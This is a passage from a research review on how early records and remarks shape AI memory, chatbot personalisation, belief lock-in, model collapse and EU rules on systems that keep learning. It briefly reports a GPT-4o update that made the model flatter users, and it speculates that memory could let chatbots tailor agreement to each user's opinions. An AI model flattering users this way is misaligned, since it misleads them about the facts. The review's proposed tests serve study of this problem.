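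After only 100 tasks, the same combination scored 81%, compared with 84% for just adding successes. The difference is within the usual variation, but Sarukkai and colleagues found similar dips in small stores that used only the copying method. They explain that results from so few tasks are a poor guide to a store's quality. A developer who copies the store that leads early may therefore be spreading one that did well by luck.

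Checked rules can also be valuable. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen on 30 app-based tasks with right rules, deliberately wrong rules or no rules. GPT-5.5 wrote both the right and the wrong rules. Qwen completed 40% of the tasks with the right rules, 23% with none and 20% with the wrong ones. The test was small, so compared with having no rules, these differences amount to about five more tasks completed with the right rules and about one fewer with the wrong ones.

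Adding checked rules to a system that already works well can make it worse. In another test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before it was stored, which raised a rule-storing agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the rules that passed to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, and they didn't establish why.

### Tracing what came from a bad record

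An operator who discovers a bad record needs to know what the system derived from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that the system log which items it used to make each new one. If a source is found to be wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it and rebuilds what it can from sound material. It returns an item to use only after the item passes a set of tests.

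Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. With a complete log, Zhao and colleagues' method leaves none, by design. But small gaps in the log have large effects:

| Links missing from the log | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These figures are close to what we would expect if the system could reach each affected item only through a chain of about 19 links, where one missing link breaks the chain. Withdrawal also takes useful material away from the agent. Depending on the benchmark and the kind of change, the method restored only 5% to 45% of the items it had a way to repair.

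Links to sources also let an agent check a lesson before following it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe a stored rule about examining an object under a lamp in ALFWorld. According to the rule, the task was over once the object was beside the lit lamp, but the run that the rule came from contradicted this. An agent that followed the rule failed a task it could do without memory. The researchers examined 355 failures on tasks that agents had reliably solved without memory. In 52% of them, the agent had followed something in its memory, and in 20% the item was wrong.

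WikiTrace, a system built by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to the run it came from and tells the agent to check that run if the lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. An agent using it averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for an agent with the same lessons but no access to the runs. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. But Lee and colleagues built the memory once and then froze it, so they didn't test whether checking sources stops faulty lessons from producing new ones.

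### Deriving the lessons again

An operator that has kept the raw records can delete every lesson and derive new ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. When the model derived lessons from all the correct solutions together, it still solved all 19, even after repeating the process 50 times. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

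Another of their experiments measured how much earlier lessons distort later ones. GPT-5.4 received the same puzzles and solutions in the same order each time, but the researchers varied what it could see or change when it wrote its lessons. After 400 steps, its accuracy on other puzzles was:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
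| Adds and deletes lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

When the model could only add lessons, hiding the earlier ones raised accuracy by 20 points. This is stronger evidence that existing lessons can spoil new ones than the flagged rules are, because the researchers controlled what the model saw. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the first lessons, since all the earlier lessons could influence each new one. Letting the model delete lessons also recovered 14 points, so some of the damage was reversible without starting again.

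Raw records take up increasing space, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense them. Periodically rebuilding the lessons from a large batch of records would avoid updating them after every task. But the batch would still include runs in which, for example, the agent searched every cupboard because of a faulty rule, and those runs could produce the same rule again. To exclude them, the operator would also need a log of which rules were in the agent's prompt during each run.

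## Assistants that remember their users, and users who settle into habits

When a chatbot keeps notes about its user, often only that user can tell when a note is wrong. To correct it, they need to see what the chatbot has stored and which notes affected an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed their chatbots' memory in 2026, and all three now show users at least part of it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

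ChatGPT's first memory, launched in April 2024, was a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT usually added to the list only after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip, and that entries tended to go stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and writes memories without being asked. A stronger version, which began rolling out in June 2026, keeps updating a broad summary of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says users can switch back to the old list where the option is available.

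Claude's memory has moved the other way, from a summary to separate entries. The older version, still available to some business customers, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the newer version, which saves individual topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has changed, Claude can already take that into account in the next conversation. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics.

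Gemini can save facts on request, such as that the user doesn't own a car, and can also draw on past chats. In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was extending the use of past chats to free users outside Europe. In November, Google began to roll out a Memory summary that lets people see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the feature was officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan but also worked on a free account elsewhere.

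These designs treat early remarks differently. A saved fact stays until someone removes it, even after it stops being true. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once told ChatGPT they were in Singapore asks which take-out places are still open. Using the stale memory, ChatGPT suggests places open in Singapore at 5:19 on a Sunday morning, although the user is back home in California. Dreaming is meant to prevent this by updating a note about a coming trip to say that the trip is past.

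Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for ChatGPT's 2025 and 2026 memory systems. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. "Long-term accuracy", which apparently measures whether answers allow for the passage of time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so about a quarter of those answers were still wrong.

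The scores don't show how many failures came from outdated notes and how many from good notes lost in an update. Losing good notes is a real risk, since GPT-5.4 did worse in the puzzle experiments when it kept rewriting its lessons than when it only added new ones.

### Deleting a fact from every place that holds it

A fact about a user can be hard to delete because it is often stored in several places. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both and to remove the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to something less often.

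It can also be hard to find out what ChatGPT is using. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still draw on. A "Sources" list under some answers links to the chats, notes or files that contributed, but may not show everything that influenced the answer.

ChatGPT's broadest memory reset deletes the information shown in the summary and turns memory off, but keeps past chats. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. An old misunderstanding could then come back, much as an agent can relearn a deleted rule from the runs that produced it.

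Resetting Claude's memory permanently deletes everything in it, and a user who turns memory on again starts with none. Users can also read, edit or delete individual topics. The newer version of memory keeps a topic after the user deletes the chat it came from, whereas the older version removed deleted chats from its summary. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so a fact may come up again if the user deletes the topic but keeps the chat. Anthropic offers an experimental way to move memories between Claude and other AI services, which would let old memories remain in use after a user leaves the product that created them.

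*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) explains that Gemini's Memory summary makes details easier to find and remove by showing them in a single window. If a fact came from a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini could find the fact again in a remaining chat or in the app.

### From one remark to many

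An assistant's memory can also mislead even when it is accurate. OpenAI shows two answers to the same request for help planning a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests spending one of three days in Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India. When it remembers that the user is interested in wildlife photography, it suggests spending a full day at a bird park, a river-themed zoo and a night safari, and advises against a packed day of famous sights.

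This is useful if it reflects what the user wants, but it could also start a feedback loop. Someone who follows the plan might ask which lens to take on the night safari, and later how to edit photographs of birds. Those chats add evidence of an interest in wildlife to the assistant's memory, so the plan for the next trip may include even more wildlife. The same person might have enjoyed temples just as much but had less reason to mention them.

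How long the tilt lasts depends on how much the user says unprompted. Suppose a user likes wildlife and temples equally but happens to mention wildlife first. A quarter of their remarks about travel are unprompted and split evenly between the two, while the rest follow the assistant's suggestions, which match the current mix in its memory. If every remark counts equally, this is the urn with outside additions, and the record has to grow 16-fold to halve the tilt. If recent remarks count more, as in an exponential average, the tilt fades sooner, but it takes four times as long as it would if every remark were unprompted.

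A user who notices that memory is tilting the assistant's answers can end the tilt with a one-sentence instruction, so this isn't lock-in. Users can check for it by asking the same question without memory. ChatGPT has an unpersonalised temporary chat, and Gemini has an option to redo a personalised answer without personalisation.

### Five days with and without memory

The loop would be stronger if memory also led people to reveal more about themselves. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this by researchers at Google DeepMind. The analysis covered 992 people who had discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received a summary of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a summary of a survey the person had filled in before the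 trial.

Neither kind of personalisation significantly changed how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, how much they thought they had disclosed, how much they regretted sharing information, or how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice. Closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than memory. The trial was planned to be large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

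The chat logs and the questionnaires gave slightly different results. The number of personal disclosures the researchers counted in the logs grew by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. The averages were 3.34 and 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, people unknowingly tell a chatbot more when it has memory, which gives it more to remember.

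People in both personalised groups were also less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise, which the control group's chatbot didn't have, may explain the difference.

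Early remarks had little chance to steer later conversations in the trial, because the researchers set a topic for each day and told the chatbot to keep to it. The null results therefore concern people's attitudes and behaviour, and don't show whether a different conversation on day one would have changed the advice on day five.

The trial also didn't measure sycophancy. Akbulut and colleagues warn that a sycophantic chatbot with access to a user's worldview could tailor its advice to fit, and they leave the question to future research. The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users in general, but memory could lead the same weights to support opposite views for different users. If the chatbot then saved each user's pleased reply as further evidence of their opinion, the agreement could reinforce itself.

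To test whether memory causes sycophancy, researchers could give copies of a chatbot different notes about a user and ask each copy the same factual question. Some notes would record an opinion the user holds, some would record the opposite opinion, and some would be irrelevant, because any extra text can change an answer. Memory would be causing sycophancy if the chatbot's account of the facts shifted towards whichever opinion was in the note.

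### Where a memory sits in the prompt

A stored note affects an answer only if the model uses it, and that can depend on where the note is in the prompt. In the DeepMind trial, the summary was in the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. Claude searches past chats through a tool call during the conversation, so the results come later in the prompt.

Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. To find out why, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order recalled nearly all of it, but tended to start from the beginning. Those trained to repeat only the last one to seven words did best on the words nearest the end. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks at once recalled the beginning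 and end of the list better than the middle. A Llama model with 1 billion weights still recalled nearly everything, so the weakness in the middle may shrink as models grow.

Models trained to recall the end of a list predictably favor the end. It is more surprising that models trained to repeat the whole list favor the beginning, since every word matters equally in that task. Salvatore and colleagues trace this partly to left-to-right processing. At each position, models such as GPT-2 and Llama can use only the current word and the ones before it, so the first noun is available at all 64 positions in the list and the last noun at only one.

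An older kind of network that also reads in order favoured the beginning of the list too. T5, a model whose encoder reads the list in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start from any of them. T5 differs from the other models in more than its reading direction, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

A second contributor is the attention sink, a tendency for some parts of a model to give most of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks made the models worse at recalling the list overall, especially its beginning, but didn't significantly change their recall of the last few words.

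A study of several tasks in one prompt found that the earlier ones suffered more. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights some examples of judging whether a text is positive or negative, then the same number of examples of sorting news by topic. They measured its accuracy on the first task with and without the news examples:

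| Examples of each task | First task alone | First task after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 49.6% |
| 19 | 92.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The model lost the ability even though its weights hadn't changed and the original examples were still in the prompt.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of attention, which predicts each answer from an average of all the examples so far. With five equally long tasks, the first task's share of the examples falls from all of them when it ends to a fifth after the last task, while the fourth task's share falls only from a quarter to a fifth. The first task therefore loses the most even though all five count equally in the final average, so this explanation doesn't depend on recent examples counting more. The Qwen test can't settle whether the explanation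 is right, because the same task always came first.

Both studies can be right because they measured different abilities. The models in the first study had to find words in a list, and no word contradicted another. The Qwen model had to choose between two sets of examples that called for different kinds of answer. A model may be able to quote the first line of its prompt without acting on it.

A chatbot's note that the user has a nut allergy is more like a word in a list, because the later conversation seldom contradicts it. A note that the user prefers short answers is more like a task, and several long answers in the same conversation could outweigh it. But neither study tested a chatbot's memory, and both used models far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

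### Users who keep their first phrases

People bring their own habits to a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of a public website that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. They looked only at the first message of each session and separated the task from the phrasing around it. In "please write a poem about rain", for instance, the phrasing is "please" and the rest is the task.

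Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new phrasings. For the 2,032 most persistent users, the formulas that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the data give these averages:

| Sessions so far | Kinds of task tried | Kinds of phrasing tried |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Successive messages from the same person also became more alike over time. This trend nearly disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's sessions, so it depended on the order of the sessions. Different users didn't converge on the same phrasing.

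Users often repeated phrases from their early sessions. Of 1,911 users, 318 wrote "please" in at least one of their first five sessions. They used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 words and phrases, people who used one early were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it later as people who hadn't. For a comma or the letter "b", which have little to do with how someone addresses a chatbot, the ratio was only a little over 2.

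These ratios don't show that the first sessions shaped the later ones, because lifelong habits would produce much the same numbers. Suppose 15% of people say "please" in 30% of their sessions, everyone else says it in 1%, and nobody ever changes. About 17% of people would then say it in their first five sessions, the same share as in the study. Those early users would say it in 23% of later sessions and everyone else in 2%, a 12-fold difference, close to the 11.5-fold difference in the study.

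Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each person a separate baseline. But the model assumes that the baselines are unrelated to early use, which is in doubt because polite people say "please" both early and late. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't support causal claims. The history of the urn that settled at 80% red leaves the same doubt.

They also found that people who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions kept using the site longer. The same caution applies, since curious or highly motivated people might do both. A company could test whether early experience matters by randomly assigning newcomers different sample prompts and comparing their phrasing months later.

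Settled habits could change when users moved to a new model. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4, which became fully available on the site in October 2023. Their last few messages to GPT-3.5 were very similar to one another, but their first messages to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a typical beginner's messages differ from each other. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration. But their measure compares new messages with old ones, so it would also rise if people had switched from one fixed phrasing to another. These users also chose when to switch, and may have wanted GPT-4 for different tasks.

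Users' phrasing also varied with the purpose of a chat, most of all when they wanted emotional support. Their habits could therefore change with the task or the model.

The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT's memory feature. People now use much more capable models, some of which save users' preferences for how they respond. A chatbot that adapts to a person's first way of asking gives them less reason to try another, but these logs can't show how often that happens.

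## A population that learns from a model trained on its opinions

An assistant's memory lets a person's early remarks shape the advice they get later. A shared model could affect everyone similarly, because companies train it on what people write, and its answers influence what they write next. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

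### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement, with some random error, and averages it with their earlier ones. They also tell the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines this result with their own measurements.

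Every belief has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which measures how confident the person is. Doubling the number of measurements doubles the precision. To combine two beliefs, people average them, weighted by precision, and add the precisions. This is correct when the beliefs rest on separate evidence. But the AI's belief already includes what each person told it earlier, so people count their own measurements again. They then pass their exaggerated confidence back to the AI, which treats it as new evidence.

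Trust determines how far the exaggeration goes. The AI accepts a share λ1 of each person's stated precision, and each person accepts a share λ2 of the AI's. Suppose there are 100 people and both shares are 0.11. If one person's evidence has a precision of 1, the AI counts it as 0.11, and each person counts 0.11 of that, or 0.0121. Across 100 people, this adds up to 1.21. In general, a round trip multiplies evidence by

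(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

where N is the number of people plus the AI. If this product is at most 1, the group's combined beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, they settle on a wrong value with probability 1. Qiu and colleagues' theorem is worded as if it were about each person's private average, but that always converges to the truth, with or without an AI. Their proof is about the combined beliefs.

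### The weight of the first measurements

A round trip takes two steps, from people to the AI and back, so the amplification per step is the square root of the product. In the example, it is 1.1. New measurements arrive at a constant rate while the recycled evidence grows by 10% a step, and the earliest measurements have been round the loop most often. In the final belief, a measurement's weight shrinks on average by the amplification factor for each step later it arrives:

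| (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | Amplification per step | Weight of first 10 steps | Weight of first 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.01 | 9% | 22% |
| 1.10 | 1.05 | 38% | 70% |
| 1.21 | 1.10 | 61% | 91% |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 98% | over 99.9% |

This is both primacy and lock-in. At a factor of 1.1, all measurements after step 50 would together have less than 1% of the weight, so the group would barely adjust its belief if the lake's depth changed then. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, and the group settled on a false value every time.

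"False" here only means not exactly right. In the example with 100 people, the equations imply a typical final error of about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the errors in so many people's early measurements largely cancel out. Someone would need more than a thousand measurements of their own to notice a difference that small. The final error would be much larger if the first measurements all shared the same error, for instance because everyone had first read about a subject in the same mistaken article. The model assumes that errors are independent, so it leaves out the case in which lock-in would do the most harm.

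How easily a large population crosses the threshold also depends on how the AI combines people's evidence. If it adds up everyone's evidence, a million people would reach the threshold with trust of only 0.001 in each direction. If it treats the whole crowd as one average person, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't hold automatically for large groups, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

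### A hundred agents and one authority

The simulation replaced numbers with opinions in plain language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own, and the people updated theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

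On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started divided, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9.

The instructions could have produced much of this. They told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, and the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. Copying alone can also make a group uniform, as in the fixed-size store that copies its own entries. If 100 agents were split evenly between two opinions and each copied a randomly chosen opinion from the previous round, they would all hold the same opinion after about 140 rounds on average, without any trust or double counting. A useful control would be an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions.

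The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows convergence but can't show lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to add such evidence in future.

Language models' stated opinions also shift differently from people's. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six language models imitate each person. The models changed their stance more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and chose neutral positions too often. Pohl and colleagues warn that such errors can build up over many rounds. Their models drifted towards the middle, whereas Qiu and colleagues' agents drifted to the extremes, which again suggests that the results depend heavily on the instructions.

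### Real conversations after a new release

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, the public collection of chats that Zhu and colleagues used to study users' phrasing. It contained 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch.

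Their main measure of diversity picks pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

Here T is the size of the whole tree and B is the size of that branch. D is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

If the feedback loop reduces diversity, a new model version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss. Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched versions. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest the rise may have come from users discovering more things to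 do with a versatile tool. On another measure, diversity also seemed to rise after the last GPT-3.5 switch, though the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change did not come only from different people joining. Diversity fell on all six measures after version changes, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

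A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data. It may be better at some tasks or refuse others, and either could change what people ask. To isolate the loop's effect, a company could train two copies of a model, one with recent human data and one without, and randomly assign users to them. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say AI companies are best placed to run randomised trials.

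WildChat may not be as roughly representative as Qiu and colleagues assumed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat had far more expert users and automated requests than typical chatbot use. In the Copilot data, changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes in individuals, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. A fall in a site's overall diversity may therefore reflect a change in who uses it, so the weaker results for individual users are more relevant.

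### Whether people would notice

The mathematical model assumes that nobody realises they are hearing their own evidence again. That assumption is realistic for language models even when the repetition is labelled. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports about a yes-or-no question and stated which reports only passed on earlier ones. After ordinary training on the right probabilities, eight repetitions still shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. Training the models to keep their answer when a report added nothing new cut this shift by about 90%.

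The method needs a record of where each report came from. A company might have one for its own model's answers, but not for an opinion that someone picked up from a chatbot and later posted on a forum.

The next assumption is that trust stays constant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people started out trusting an AI adviser and lost trust only when they saw it fail. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the always-right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

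Constant trust is therefore a reasonable assumption where nobody can check the answer, as with many moral and political questions, but a poor one for questions such as whether a piece of code runs. Qiu and colleagues extended their theorem to trust that varies slowly and differs between people, but the extended theorem still requires total amplification to stay above the threshold.

If trust falls far enough, the lock-in ends. Suppose both trust levels drop from 0.11 to 0.09 after step 50, which brings the product down to 0.81. After about 30 more steps, evidence recycled before the drop makes up less than half of the combined belief, and its share keeps shrinking. Recovery is this quick because everyone in the model remembers their own measurements separately from what the AI told them, which real people may not be able to do.

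### Facts from outside the loop

Qiu and colleagues name two forces that could prevent lock-in: abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people, and fact-checking by users. They leave open how strong these forces are.

Within the model, unlike in the urn with outside additions, a steady supply of outside evidence isn't enough. It arrives in fixed amounts while the recycled evidence grows exponentially, so its share shrinks towards zero. A fact-check helps only if it reduces people's trust in the AI, or if they let it replace their earlier beliefs instead of adding it to them.

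*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on runaway confidence. In its setup, people receive one piece of evidence at the start and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know. An AI trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds its summary back to them. People listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's early evidence already counts for too much.

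If the AI updates quickly, it tracks these distorted beliefs closely and reinforces them. Below a certain updating speed, a developer can weight the groups so that the AI improves the final consensus across a whole range of societies, but above that speed practically no choice of weights does this. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the consensus worse. Separate AI systems, each trained by the people who know most about its topic, improve learning in every case Acemoglu and colleagues consider.

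This is also theory, and we can't use it to compare early evidence with late evidence because no evidence arrives after the start. It does suggest that retraining very frequently on users' opinions has a drawback, where "frequently" is relative to how fast people influence one another.

Experiments with people have tested parts of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and their answers were slightly biased. An AI trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who saw its judgements became more biased themselves. People who saw only other people's judgements did not. This shows that the bias was amplified over one round, but researchers would have to feed new answers back to the AI many times to show whether a first group's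 bias persists.

Mixed groups of people and AI agents don't always become more uniform. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups better balanced diversity with creativity. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports preliminary results in which mixed groups were the least polarised. Lower polarisation could mean that people found common ground or that minority opinions disappeared, so a study of lock-in would also have to test whether the agreement survives new evidence.

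### Model collapse

A similar loop can occur without people. In model collapse, generative models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones. The outcome depends largely on whether developers keep the old data.

Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and the random error in each batch has a variance of 1. If developers replace the data each time, the variance grows by 1 per generation and reaches 100 after 100 generations. If they accumulate the data, the second batch is half of the total, so its error adds 1/4. The third adds 1/9, and so on, so the total variance never exceeds 1.65.

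*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found this contrast in practice. According to a summary by Schaeffer, one of the researchers, language models trained on simple stories got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to that data. The same was true of models that generate images or molecules.

However, accumulation also gives the earliest data the most influence. In the example, chance errors in the original real dataset account for 1 of the 1.65 units of error, or about 61%. Without new real data, the error stays limited but never disappears. Accumulation therefore behaves like Pólya's urn, whereas replacement resembles the fixed-size store.

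Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied what happens when some new real data arrives with each batch and nobody can tell it apart from the synthetic data. For bell-curve distributions, they proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

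Any fixed share of real data is enough, however small, and even a shrinking share works if it shrinks slowly enough. The lock-in model follows the same pattern. At or below the threshold, the shares of fresh evidence add up without limit, but above it they shrink so fast that their total is finite, and the belief stops short of the truth.

Convergence can still be too slow to help. The average converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly if the share is larger. Friedman's urn has the same threshold, and with 10% real data an early error fades as slowly as it does in the urn with 10% outside additions. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still recommend detecting synthetic data where possible. Their experiments with an image generator were consistent with the theory.

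Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it is significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model whose error has stopped growing may still have collapsed.

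For a model that learns people's opinions, keeping the original data solves only part of the problem. Turgeman and Tirer's real data comes from a source that the model can't influence, but people who talk to a chatbot may form opinions that depend on it. Filtering out machine-written text wouldn't remove that influence, because people can express those opinions entirely in their own words. A company could regularly survey people who don't use its model, much as Music Lab kept an independent group of listeners. Those people would still read and hear what the model's users say, so the survey would become less independent as use of the model spread.

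## Rules for AI products that change after release

Two sets of rules deal directly with AI products that keep learning after release. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to limit feedback loops. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get planned updates approved in advance. Neither set covers an ordinary coding assistant, so Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint every five hours without having to comply with either.

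### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any remaining feedback loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

Suppose a hiring tool learns from how well the people it shortlisted did after they were hired. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college low in its first month, the employer hires few of them, and the tool gets little evidence of its mistake. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to this feedback loop but doesn't prescribe a particular remedy. The developer could ask recruiters to interview some applicants chosen at random, which is called forced exploration.

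Early data can also have too much influence without a feedback loop, for instance if the developer repeatedly trains a small model on its first few hundred applications. Article 15(1) covers that case by requiring appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The consistency requirement alone does little to prevent the problem, because a tool can perform consistently while repeating a mistake it has made since its first week.

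*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness rules. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a section on how systems that continue to learn can degrade, with practical advice on mitigating this.

### Changes that the provider planned

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

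For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. In most high-risk areas, including employment and education, the provider carries out that assessment itself.

Providers can choose how broadly to describe future changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer's hiring software. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model regularly on the last twelve months of applications, or only changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist.

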